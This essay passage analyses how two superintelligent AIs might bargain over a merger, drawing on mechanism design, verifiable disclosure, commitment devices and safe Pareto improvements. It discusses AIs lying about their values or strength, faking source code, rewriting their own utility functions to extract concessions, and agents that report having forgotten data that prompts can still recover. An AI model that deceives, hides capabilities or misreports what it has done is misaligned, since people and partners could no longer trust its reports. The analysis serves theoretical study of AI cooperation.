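James Parco and Amnon Rapoport had tested the same bonus in 2004, listing it separately in the instructions, and found that people still misstated their values. Parco and Murphy suspected that the participants hadn't understood the bonus, so they gave 40 students the simplified formulas above, without mentioning a bonus, and had them bargain for 50 rounds with randomly changing partners.

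The clearer instructions helped but didn't solve the problem. The table shows the share of offers that were exactly truthful and the share that misstated the participant's value by more than five units in the direction that usually helps in bargaining.

| | Truthful, buyers | Truthful, sellers | Misstated, buyers | Misstated, sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 9.7% | 2.5% | 67.9% | 81.2% |
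| Bonus with simplified instructions | 30.9% | 22.2% | 44.9% | 40.5% |

Pairs in the simplified version made about 89 per cent of the deals that honest offers would have produced, compared with about 80 per cent when the instructions listed the bonus separately. The gap between offers and true values narrowed over the 50 rounds, so some participants were learning. With only two sessions of 20 people, the experiment can't show how far the learning would have gone.

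A few participants did the opposite, with buyers offering more than the item was worth to them or sellers asking for less. One buyer did this in 31 of the 50 rounds. This can be profitable if both sides do it, because a buyer who always offers 200 and a seller who always asks for 0 trade every time and collect the bonus at the experimenters' expense. An outsider who subsidised a merger to keep two AIs honest would face the same risk.

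Parco and Murphy think people may have an innate bias towards misrepresenting their values when they bargain. The habit is understandable, since shading offers usually makes sense without a bonus, but two AIs that can work out their best strategy need not share it. Even so, suspecting the habit in a rival can give an AI a reason to lie, because under the expected-externality payments honesty is best only against an honest opponent. If B claims only four fifths of its true value and A's value is 0.5, A does best by claiming 0.625. Gorelkina (2017) finds that the mechanism may fail when participants reason only a few steps ahead about each other, but that a designer can adjust it to restore efficiency.

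## When values and strength can be proved

Quotas and payments remove the incentive for some lies, but they still depend on what A and B say about themselves, and they do nothing about lies about strength. Suppose B can show A evidence that B couldn't have faked, for example by letting A count its weapons or read its code. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. B can't prove anything false, but it can keep quiet or prove something true but vague, for example that it would win a conflict at least 40 per cent of the time. Whether two superintelligences could produce such evidence is a separate question, and even if they could, each would still have to decide whether to show it.

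### Why silence gives a side away

Suppose B would win a war with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. B knows which, and A thinks the three are equally likely. The successor gives B a share equal to A's estimate of B's chance of winning. If no type of B proved its strength, A's estimate would be 0.4, so B would get 0.4. But the strongest type can get 0.6 by proving its strength, so it does. A silent B must then be one of the other two types, which win 0.3 of the time on average, so the middle type gets more by proving its 0.4.

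| Types that prove their strength | What a silent B gets | Who would gain by proving next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.4 | The 0.6 type |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | The 0.4 type |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | Nobody |

The weakest type never has to prove anything, because A can infer its strength from its silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains why every type's strength must be revealed in Grossman and Milgrom's games, because whenever several types stay silent together, at least one of them would do better by proving its strength.

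If unravelling works, the successor can give B more when B is stronger without any risk of war. No peaceful rule could do this when A had to take B's word. The argument also applies to some values. Under Nash's rule, a side that is dividing one resource wants to look more tolerant of risk, so the most tolerant type has a reason to prove its tolerance, then the next most tolerant, and so on.

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that every type wants to push the other side's beliefs in the same direction. But a weak B usually wants to look strong, and a strong B that hopes to win a war by surprise may want to look weak. If both do, they form a circle in which each type wants to pass for the other. Jeanne Hagenbach, Frédéric Koessler and Eduardo Perez-Richet showed in 2014 that full disclosure is possible if the types form no such circle. With a circle, there may be no worst type for A to assume when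 B keeps quiet.

### When unravelling stops

Proving its strength may lower B's payoff, perhaps because B has to take weapons out of service for A to examine. Suppose the loss is 0.15. The strongest type still nets 0.45 by proving its strength. If only that type does so, a silent B gets 0.3. The middle type would net just 0.25 from proof, so it stays silent, and the weakest type also gets 0.3. But if A expected the middle type to prove its strength, a silent B would get only 0.2, and the middle type would choose to prove it.

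Proving their values or strength might take AIs a long time. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes AIs that can't verify each other's values or strength but could design more transparent successors. If designing them is slow and difficult, an AI that tries may fall dangerously behind its rival.

A may also not know whether B has proof of its strength. Suppose B has proof only half the time, however strong it is, and the two stronger types show it when they can. Every weak B and half of the others then stay silent. Together they would win 0.35 of the time on average, so a weak B gets 0.35 instead of 0.2. A strong B without proof would also get only 0.35. If war would leave it 0.1 worse off, it expects 0.5 from fighting, so it fights. Iraq had a similar difficulty in 2002, when it could no longer prove that it had destroyed its weapons.

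Whether an AI proves its strength also depends on whether it gains from doing so. In the earlier example, B wins a war 30 per cent of the time if weak and 60 per cent if strong, and war costs each side 0.1. Suppose A makes a final offer after seeing B's evidence. A strong B gains nothing from proof, since A then offers it only 0.5, which is what it expects from war. If A thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that B is weak, it will offer a silent B 0.5 to avoid war, and both types can stay silent. In another equilibrium, A takes silence as a sign of weakness and offers 0.2. A strong B then loses nothing by proving its strength, and a weak B gets 0.2.

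Ali and colleagues prove that equilibria of games of this kind can yield, at least approximately, every pair of payoffs that any scheme for releasing B's information could produce. In one of their examples, a shopper could prove how much she values a product, but the seller would then charge her that price. So unravelling is more plausible under a merging rule that promises B part of what peace saves than in a negotiation where A can take all of it.

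### The country with a weak point

The most important obstacle to a merger may be that proof of strength also reveals something an enemy could use. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds its main example around this problem. Two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 2's army is either weak or strong. It also has a weak point in one of two places, which country 1 thinks are equally likely. Country 1 would gain by attacking the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't guess. If country 2 lets inspectors assess its army, they will also see the weak point.

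We can add a weak point to our own example. Suppose A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.1 if A attacks the right place, and A loses 0.08 if it attacks the wrong place. A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. Without proof, A offers 0.2 and a strong B fights, as before.

If B lets the inspectors in without conditions, there is no war, but A offers only what B would expect to get from fighting and then attacks the weak point. Both types of B are worse off than before, so both refuse inspection. In the last row of the table, B admits the inspectors only after A has bound itself to give B a share equal to B's chance of winning and not to attack the weak point.

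| | Strong B gets | Weak B gets | A expects | Chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B proves nothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 50% |
| B admits inspectors with no conditions | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B admits inspectors on conditions | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0 |

This arrangement, called conditional disclosure, saves everything that war or a sneak attack would have destroyed. On these terms B gets the whole saving, but other terms would divide it differently.

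B wouldn't need the conditions if it could prove its strength without showing the weak point. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), points out that AIs may find it hard to prove one fact about themselves without revealing others. An AI might have to hand over its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network that has no clearly separate parts, and a rival could search these for flaws.

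Sometimes the two facts are inseparable. In an example from the same version, a village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, and the higher they camp, the stronger they are. An attacker wants to land close to them, while the village, at the foot of the mountain, wants the attacker to land as far from its houses as possible. The warriors' position therefore reveals both their strength and where to land. The village may reveal any part of this information, but in the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton find, it reveals the position only if the warriors' strength is above about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it keeps quiet, and there is a war.

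### Devices that open only for matching devices

Conditional disclosure seems circular. B won't show A anything until A has committed to a generous share, but A won't commit to one until B has committed to showing its true strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having both sides submit commitment devices, which are binding sets of instructions, at the same time. Each device determines whether its owner discloses its type and what its owner then does, depending on the device the other side submitted.

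Suppose A and B have the same bargain in mind. Each submits a device that checks whether the other side's device is the one that corresponds to this bargain. If it is, the device discloses everything and carries out the bargain. Otherwise, it discloses nothing and punishes the other side as severely as possible. Each device only has to recognise the other, not predict what it will do.

The idea comes from work on program equilibrium, in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If each player submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other's program would then defect.

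DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any outcome that meets two conditions. It must be feasible, meaning the sides could bring it about by some joint plan, possibly involving lotteries, if they knew each other's types. It must also meet a participation constraint, meaning each side, knowing only its own type, must expect at least as much as it could get while the other side did its best to punish it.

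If A submits the matching device, it gets its share of the bargain. If it submits anything else, B's device discloses nothing and punishes A, so A gets at most the amount in the participation constraint. The bargain gives A at least that much, so A can't gain by switching, and neither can B. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a side less than this amount, because that side could submit a device that secured it.

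The punishing device has to hide its owner's type, since a side that knows it may be able to escape the worst of the punishment. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had studied devices that disclose their owner's type to everyone and then punish those who don't reciprocate. These can support fewer outcomes, because a cheat learns the punisher's type before being punished.

This participation constraint may be weaker than in a merger where each side can simply refuse and fight, because a device can bind its owner to a punishment that harms the owner too. In our example, A could bind itself to fight and also to attack one of the two possible weak points at random, which would never benefit A in itself. This would lower what B could expect from refusing, so A could get B to accept a worse bargain. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that each side does as well as it would in an ordinary war.

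### Why the rule no longer has to reward honesty

Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who could submit commitment devices but couldn't prove their types. In her setting, the outcome must also be incentive compatible. The bargain that gives a strong B 0.6 and a weak B 0.3 is not, because a weak B would claim to be strong.

With conditional disclosure, a weak B is still just as eager for the deal a strong B would get, but it can't get that deal by lying. The bargain uses the type that B has proved, and a weak B can't prove that it is strong. If it proves nothing, A's device punishes it. The incentive-compatibility condition exists to stop sides from choosing a false report, so it is unnecessary when they can't make one.

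The revelation principle still holds for negotiations in which A and B only make claims, but neither it nor the theorems that rely on it limit A and B when they can prove their values and strength. Fey and Ramsay found that no rule could always keep the peace if B was likely enough to be weak and the losses from war were small enough. Here the bargain based on proven odds always keeps the peace, because each side gets 0.1 more than it would expect from war against the rival it actually faces.

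Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about trade also stops applying when both sides can prove their values. If A owns a galaxy, they can trade whenever B values it more than A does, at the price halfway between their values. For example, if A values the galaxy at 0.5 and B values it at 0.7, A sells it for 0.6. Without proof, A would have kept it. The average gain from trade rises from 9/64 to 1/6, the most possible.

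Both sides must still agree beforehand on how likely each type is, because their expectations determine which bargains they would accept. If the bargain involves a lottery, they also need a source of randomness that neither can rig.

### Programs that simulate each other

Devices that cooperate only with particular other devices are fragile, because two AIs designed separately might punish each other for having different code even if both are willing to disclose and carry out the same bargain. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that checks what the other program does.

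They start from a program that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a small probability, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until a simulated program cooperates unconditionally. The program simulating it copies that move, and the cooperation passes back up the chain. Without the small probability of unconditional cooperation, the simulations would never end.

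In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, a program usually discloses its owner's type only if the simulated programs disclose theirs and play their part in the bargain, but sometimes it discloses unconditionally. A shared random signal makes all the programs disclose unconditionally at the same levels of simulation. The programs also can't detect how deep in the chain of simulations they are. If they could, a dishonest program might cooperate when simulated and cheat in the real negotiation.

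Because the program sometimes cooperates unconditionally, a partner may gain by cheating. If ε is the probability of unconditional cooperation, the gain is at most (1/(1 − ε)² − 1) times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 2 per cent of that payoff when ε is 1 per cent and about 23 per cent when ε is 10 per cent. A smaller ε lowers this limit but makes the chain longer. The chain is certain to end once the random signal triggers unconditional cooperation at two levels in a row, which takes about 110 levels on average when ε is 10 per cent and about 10,000 when it is 1 per cent. The program also occasionally punishes a partner that would have cooperated.

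Source code may also contain the secrets that its owner wants to disclose only under certain conditions. B could keep the code for its strategy separate from its private information and show only the strategy. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts this would work, because the parts of an effective mind may be too interdependent for any one part to reveal how the whole will behave. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that their program can be built out of neural networks, but they leave open how to do it. They say that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and the power to bind itself that their theorem requires.

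### Delegates in a box

DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that A and B each put a copy of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read all of each other's code but can't act outside the box. They work out what the commitment devices would do and send only that back to the originals. If a copy tries to pass on something the other side's device withholds, the box deletes everything inside it. In our example, A would learn B's strength, but would learn the location of B's weak point only if A's device had committed A to leaving it alone. Clifton suggests the same arrangement for an AI whose full disclosure would put it at a decisive disadvantage.

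People have begun to design smaller versions of this box. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes one for an inventor who needs to show an idea to an investor, when the investor won't pay before seeing it and needn't pay afterwards. Each side sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer that is meant to hide what runs inside it, even from the computer's owner, and that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. If the agents agree on a price, the program releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the whole session.

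Suppose the invention is worth 0.8 with the investor's help and 0.4 to the inventor alone. Without the box, the inventor keeps the invention secret and gets 0.4. The box lets the inventor's agent safely disclose all of it. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents then follow Nash's rule, which sets the price at 0.6 and leaves the investor with 0.2. They prove that this outcome is the only equilibrium if the hardware is secure enough and the agents serve their owners faithfully.

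The scheme can still work if the agents make mistakes, provided that the investor caps what its agent can spend and the inventor's agent can reject low offers. For a merger, the equivalent would be to forbid each delegate from accepting less than its owner expects to get from war.

Securing the hardware is a harder problem. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that stealing it would require a certain number of them to collude. Suppose three must collude, each runs a 50 per cent risk of detection, and all three are penalised if any is detected. The chance that all three go undetected is one in eight, so by their formula the secret is safe as long as it is worth no more than 21 times the penalty. That may be enough to protect an invention. But two AIs that control everything have no independent providers, and no penalty would deter anyone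 who stood to gain the universe.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and they don't need trusted hardware. B could in principle use one to prove how strong it is without exposing its weak point. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer has to know which statements to ask about. Someone who wants a forklift but asks only for proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds may end up with an elephant. A might likewise verify the size of B's arsenal and not think to ask whether it works. Merely learning that something is possible can also help a rival, as it would have if the Manhattan Project had announced a controlled chain reaction.

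Another way to protect B is to make A forget. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves a visible sign that its user has taken it. In one example, an American agent in Moscow wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents. The KGB won't pay for names it can't check, and once it has read them it has no reason to pay. If the KGB can commit to forgetting the names unless it buys them, the agent can safely show it the list.

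Software agents could come closer to this than people can. An instance of a language model could examine the secret, report a verdict, and then lose its memory of the examination. Schlegel and Sun note that unravelling assumes nobody can undo a disclosure, so deletion may change which types choose to disclose. Deletion would address the weak point in our example, because A's delegate could inspect the army, agree on B's share and forget the rest.

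But forgetting has to be enforceable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested current language-model agents and their memory systems, and no system fully carried out more than 1.5 per cent of requests to forget. A suitable prompt could usually recover the information even after the system had reported that it was gone. Schlegel and Sun would rely on trusted execution environments to enforce deletion, but they list several ways researchers have extracted secrets from them, such as observing patterns of memory access.

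Failed talks reveal information even if the record of them is perfectly deleted. In the scheme for inventors, as *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes it, the owners get no transcript if the talks fail, but they still learn that the talks failed. If A's delegate returns without a deal, A can guess that B was weaker than its demands implied or that B wanted more than A's delegate could accept.

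Clifton thinks AIs might be able to start destructive wars before they can build transparent successors or examine a rival's inner workings, in which case early AIs might be little better than humans at proving things to each other. Leskelä suggests that AIs that can't understand each other could jointly build a much more capable system to check their intentions. Neither could easily bias the system, since they would have built it together. But it would have to remain much more capable than both of them, and running it might take more resources than the agreements were worth.

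### Many bargains and no way to choose

Even if A and B can prove everything and bind themselves to anything, they still have to choose a bargain. In our example, both prefer peace to war if B gets from 0.5 to 0.7 when it is strong and from 0.2 to 0.4 when it is weak. A's expected payoff is 0.65 at the low end of these ranges and 0.45 at the high end. Any point in between meets both conditions of DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem, so each results from some pair of matching devices.

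If A submits a device for the low end and B submits one for the high end, the devices don't match, so neither side discloses anything and both carry out their punishments. They fight a war that destroys 0.2 of what is at stake, as they might have done if neither could prove anything. Clifton points out that no amount of disclosure prevents this, because each side may have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to.

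Proving their values and strength also doesn't settle which merging rule the AIs should use. A can prove that its utility levels off once it has a quarter of the universe, or that it needs 60 per cent to get anything it values. It can't prove how much it cares compared with B, because its utilities have no natural unit. Two fully transparent AIs could therefore disagree about the weights in a weighted sum, or whether to use a weighted sum at all.

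Clifton suggests that AIs could prepare for such clashes with a hierarchy of commitments. Each side would state in advance that if their first demands were incompatible, they would use a second procedure, and if they disagreed about that, a third. This would reduce the risk of war, but each side would prefer the procedure that favoured it, so they could end up arguing over procedures instead of shares.

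## Rewriting one's own values instead of lying about them

Suppose A and B can read each other's code completely, so neither can lie about its values. A can still change its values before B looks. For example, it can rewrite itself so that any share below 60 per cent really is worthless to it. B then verifies A's values, even though A adopted them only because it expected to bargain.

### Why an AI might change what it wants

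Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AI may alter its utility function so that other agents treat it better. This is surprising because an AI normally has a strong reason to keep its goals. A paperclip maximiser will usually make more paperclips if it goes on wanting paperclips than if it starts wanting thumbtacks. It could also keep its old goal and act as the changed version would, unless others respond to the goal itself. For example, pretending to have better values won't help against a villain with a brain scanner who shoots anyone whose values he dislikes.

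Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an AI to rewrite its own values. The AI must expect the change to serve its old values better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. An AI that can overpower everyone has little to gain by changing, and if nobody can see an AI's values, nobody will react to new ones. So the inspection that stops A from lying about its values also makes it worthwhile to change them.

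An AI can rewrite its own values to make its promises believable. Suppose A promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Once she has helped, A has nothing to gain from rewarding her, so she expects it to break its word and doesn't help. If A visibly changes itself so that it would hate to break its word, she can rely on the promise. Changing its values can make an AI's threats believable too. In a negotiation over $100 where both sides get nothing if they disagree, an agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents would get nothing.

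An AI probably wouldn't make itself completely unable to lie. Miller and colleagues imagine a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the surrounding crops if it can't tell which it faces. A defender with a strong castle would say so, so if the defender can't lie, its silence reveals a weak castle, and it loses the castle half the time. If the defender is known to lie, the attacker can't tell whether the castle is strong, so the defender always loses its crops but keeps its castle.

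### Sending a delegate with other preferences

Economists have long studied a version of this in which people keep their own preferences and hire someone with different ones. A seller who would accept $100,000 for a house can hire an agent who earns nothing on a sale below $150,000. A buyer who knows this has less reason to hold out for a low price. *Strategic Delegation*, an experimental study, explains that the agent's pay acts as a commitment when others can observe it and the seller can't change it.

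*Delegation and threat in bargaining* (Segendorff, 1998) models two nations that each appoint an agent to negotiate the nations' contributions to something that benefits both. In equilibrium, both nations choose agents whose preferences differ from their own. When the agents have no say over contributions if talks fail, both nations do better than they would without bargaining.

Changed preferences can also help both sides cooperate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) discusses Werner Raub's 1990 proposal for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player tells its representative to prefer cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. The representatives can then cooperate, and neither player gains by giving its representative different preferences.

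### When both sides need 60 per cent

Suppose A and B are equally strong, and each values an outcome in proportion to the share of the universe it gets. A war would destroy a quarter of everything and leave the rest to the winner, so each expects 0.375 from fighting. An even split would give each 0.5.

Now A rewrites itself so that it needs 60 per cent. B checks, and the need is real. If the successor can only choose a fixed division, B gets 0.4 by agreeing and 0.375 by fighting, so A gets its 60 per cent. By A's old values, this is a gain of 0.1 over an even split. (If the successor could use lotteries, Nash's rule would give A its 60 per cent only about 77 per cent of the time. A's expected share would be 0.46, so the change wouldn't pay.)

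If B rewrites itself in the same way, the two claims add up to 120 per cent, so no division satisfies both. The table shows the share that A and B each expect, assuming that they fight in that case.

| | B keeps its values | B comes to need 60 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps its values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| A comes to need 60 per cent | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.375 and 0.375 |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If A thinks B is less than 80 per cent likely to rewrite its values, A does better by rewriting its own. But if A can see that B has already done so, A should keep its values and accept 0.4. Each side therefore wants to rewrite first and make sure the other knows, just as Gómez's bargainers wanted to commit to their reports first.

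*The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post, describes this race among agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent yields to any commitment it already knows about, so each has a reason to commit early, before thinking carefully or learning much about its rivals. Two agents may then commit without knowing of each other's commitments. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which verification takes time, so two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent before either can see that the other has done so.

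Greater intelligence might not prevent this. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that there may be no single rational way to bargain, and that very capable agents may start from different beliefs and so make incompatible demands. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic, but one solution it discusses requires each side to choose a commitment before imagining the other accurately enough to be swayed by the other's threats.

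If both sides rewrite their values, the outcome is worse by their old values than the table shows. The winner of a war would get 75 per cent of the universe, which is more than its new values require. War therefore gives each side a 50 per cent chance of complete satisfaction, the same as tossing a coin for the whole universe. Neither side cares any longer about the quarter that war would destroy, so neither has a reason to make peace. Even if only A rewrites its values, it would turn down a guaranteed 59 per cent of the universe for a one-in-ten chance of 60 per cent.

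Later changes can do even more damage. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that both adopt an equal mix of the two goals. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their mixed values, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser voluntarily becomes an enemy of paperclips. It could have prevented this if, when it first changed its values, it had also made itself refuse any later change that its original values would count as a loss. But its partner would distrust any provision that made the shared goal easier to erase.

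### Going by what a side used to want

B could protect itself by insisting that the merger serve the values A held before it expected to bargain. In the example, A would then get half whether or not it rewrote itself, so it would have no reason to.

To tell whether A rewrote its values in anticipation of the merger, B needs evidence of what A used to want and when it began to expect a merger. A's present code may show neither. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that even after an AI has redesigned itself to be easy to read, it would take others substantial resources to verify that it hadn't secretly changed something in its surroundings first. According to the essay, others can be expected to judge an AI's honesty partly by its origins and history. But A may hold most of the records of its own history and could have edited them.

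The rule also needs a cut-off date, which may not exist. An AI might have expected to meet rivals for as long as it could reason about them, or its designers might have chosen its original values with bargaining in mind, in which case it never changed them. The rule works only as a deterrent, because once A really needs 60 per cent, it will refuse an even split, even if it would have accepted one before.

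B could instead give 60 per cent to an AI that has always needed it, but refuse to reward an AI that developed the need in order to bargain. This policy requires even more evidence, because B must know A's motive as well as its earlier values. It would also penalise harmless changes of values made for bargaining.

Another version of this refusal needs no evidence about the past, because it treats every demand above half alike. B accepts a demand for 60 per cent slightly less than five times in nine and otherwise fights. Judged by its old values, A then expects just under 0.5, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself. But an AI that has always needed 60 per cent fights almost as often as it gets a deal. The two sides must also agree that half is the right line. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI punishes demands above the Nash solution, another punishes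 demands above Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and the two end up in all-out war.

Refusing to yield also leaves B worse off once A has changed, because B gets 0.4 by yielding and only 0.375 by fighting. If B looks only at consequences, it will yield. To refuse, it must therefore bind itself in advance, and A must learn of this before it rewrites itself. In the discussion below the CLR agenda, its author objects to a similar policy because the other side may already have committed itself, expecting a different response.

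### Agreements that help whatever happens

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose making the contest's worst outcome less bad while leaving the contest itself alone. A safe Pareto improvement is a prior commitment that leaves both sides no worse off however the bargaining goes. In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each can send an army to claim it or defend its own territory. If only one country claims the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither claims it, each gets 1, and if both do, they fight a war worth −3 to each. The countries' parliaments leave the decision to representatives whose choices they can't predict.

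The parliaments can agree to let the representatives send only unarmed leaders, and to instruct them to treat a clash between leaders as a war worth −3. The representatives then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But when both claim the desert, no war follows, and each country actually gets 1. Each instruction must apply only if the other parliament gives the matching one, because otherwise a country could send an army against an unarmed leader.

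The argument assumes that representatives never pick an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. If each representative claimed the desert a quarter of the time, war would break out one time in 16, and the agreement would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments can know that the agreement won't leave them worse off without knowing how often war would happen.

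A and B could do something similar by keeping their own values and sending delegates, who may each demand 50 or 60 per cent. If both delegates demand 60, the successor splits the universe evenly, but the delegates value that outcome at 0.375, as if it were a war. The delegates should then demand 60 per cent exactly as often as before, but when both do, A and B each get 0.5 instead of 0.375.

This requires no evidence about the past, because it doesn't matter what either side used to want or why it makes its demand. It also removes an opportunity to lie, because a safe Pareto improvement doesn't require asking the players which outcome they expect. If asked, a player could claim to expect its favourite outcome, whatever it really believed, so that any compromise would look like a loss (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*).

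Each side must be able to see, at the time, that the other's delegate really follows its instructions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) instead use promises that others can check afterwards. In one example, two countries dispute a sea route. If one claims it with its navy and the other only by announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both only make announcements, they share control, which is worth 2 to each. If both use their navies, they go to war, which is worth −10 to each. If both countries expect to get nearly 5, no single agreement satisfies them, because no outcome is worth close to 10 in total.

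The two countries can instead write "navy" or "announcement" on pieces of paper and reveal them together, having agreed which real actions will follow. If both write "navy", they fight only half the time and otherwise share control, which is worth −4 to each on average. If one writes "navy" and the other "announcement", the resulting actions are worth 5 and 2 respectively. If both write "announcement", the actions are worth 3.2 to each. Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries have the same incentives as before, and every pair of choices is worth at least as much to both. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld have them fight five times in eight, which is worth −5.5, but only −4 fits the formula.) The 2026 paper also lets the sides pay each other, which makes such improvements possible in many more randomly generated games.

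A surrogate goal is a change in an agent's values that makes threats against it less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an agent that comes to care as much about preventing some harmless act as about preventing a harmful one. If a rival can see this, it may as well threaten the harmless act, and nobody suffers much if the rival carries out the threat. CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. The agent changes its values for bargaining, but this doesn't harm the other side.

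Safe Pareto improvements can create bad incentives too, because a side may demand more if it knows that a clash will do less damage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate when their demands are incompatible. According to the CLR agenda, this can leave each side at least as well off as if it had conceded everything the other demanded. In our example, each side would get at least 0.4 after a clash. If each got exactly what conceding would give it, demanding 60 per cent would never be worse than demanding half, so both would demand 60 and end up with 0.4 instead of 0.5. AIs would therefore join such a scheme, according to the agenda, only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. The agenda suggests adopting a surrogate goal before any demands are set, so that whoever sets them still has something to lose.

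A and B would also have to agree on a safe Pareto improvement before they rewrote themselves. Once both need 60 per cent, a war gives each a 50 per cent chance of getting it. Only one of them can have 60 per cent, so no agreement can make one side better off than war would without making the other worse off.

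## Can one superintelligence fool another of equal ability?

Commitment devices, delegates and conditional disclosure all work only if A can see what B is really running. People who discuss AI mergers online have argued for years about whether A could do this.

### Fake code and common interests

Sceptics argue that an AI can build its own successor in a test environment and inspect every part, but can judge a stranger only by what the stranger chooses to send. If the stranger says it wants thumbtacks and sends source code to prove it, the code may be fake, and a more capable stranger can make a better fake. Some sceptics conclude that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, unless perhaps they are instances of the same program.

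Optimists answer that war wastes resources, so both sides have a strong reason to find an alternative. They add that humans' failure to think of a reliable procedure is weak evidence that superintelligences couldn't find one. Sceptics reply with Fearon's point that each side also gains by hiding or exaggerating what it has. They expect AIs to find ways to fake any message that other AIs find ways to send.

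*Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), by the hacker George Hotz, describes a public version of this argument. Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that two superintelligences could cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Hotz thinks that each would defect after trying to persuade the other to cooperate. He thinks they disagree because they have different views on whether advanced AIs will resemble formal systems or the huge, unreadable tables of numbers inside today's neural networks. He expects them to resemble the tables, and thinks this is good.

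### A small war instead of a large one

In one optimistic proposal, A and B bind themselves to let a war over 1 per cent of the universe, or a simulated war, decide who gets everything. In the earlier example, B wins 30 per cent of the time if weak and 60 per cent if strong, and war costs each side 0.1. A war a hundredth of the size might cost each side 0.001. A weak B would then expect 0.299 instead of 0.2, and a strong B 0.599 instead of 0.5. A would also gain 0.099 in either case. Fey and Ramsay's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers procedures in which the sides only make claims about their strength, while the result of a small war depends on their actual strength.

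But the small war has to resemble the large one. B could secretly move extra forces into the disputed 1 per cent, and some weapons may work only at full scale. Either side could also distort a simulation, because each supplies the facts about its own forces. The loser also has to accept the result while it still has nearly all its weapons. A B that relies on surprise would refuse a test. In the example based on Slantchev's model, a strong B expects 0.8 from attacking an unprepared A, and proposing a test would warn A.

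Another proposal is for A to promise B a larger share if B proves that it has a hidden advantage. This is an informal version of conditional disclosure, but once B announces a hidden advantage, A has a reason to look for it. The advantage might be a way of breaking binding promises. In that case, B can't describe it without losing it, and A can't rely on anything B signs.

### Building the successor together

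An AI could prove what code it runs by replacing itself while its rival watches. Both sides would watch a new machine being built and confirm that it runs the declared program. The old AI would then transfer everything it owns to the new machine and shut down. Two AIs that can do this could just as well build one machine together and both transfer everything to it, as Dai proposed.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* objects that jointly building a third agent only moves the problem, because B could secretly build a second machine or fail to shut down. Another replies that a joint project is much easier to check than a rival. If A inspects B on B's own territory, B controls the surroundings and has to worry about spies. If both watch the third agent being built on neutral ground, neither controls much or has much to lose. This reply is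 convincing about the joint machine, but it doesn't cover anything B keeps elsewhere.

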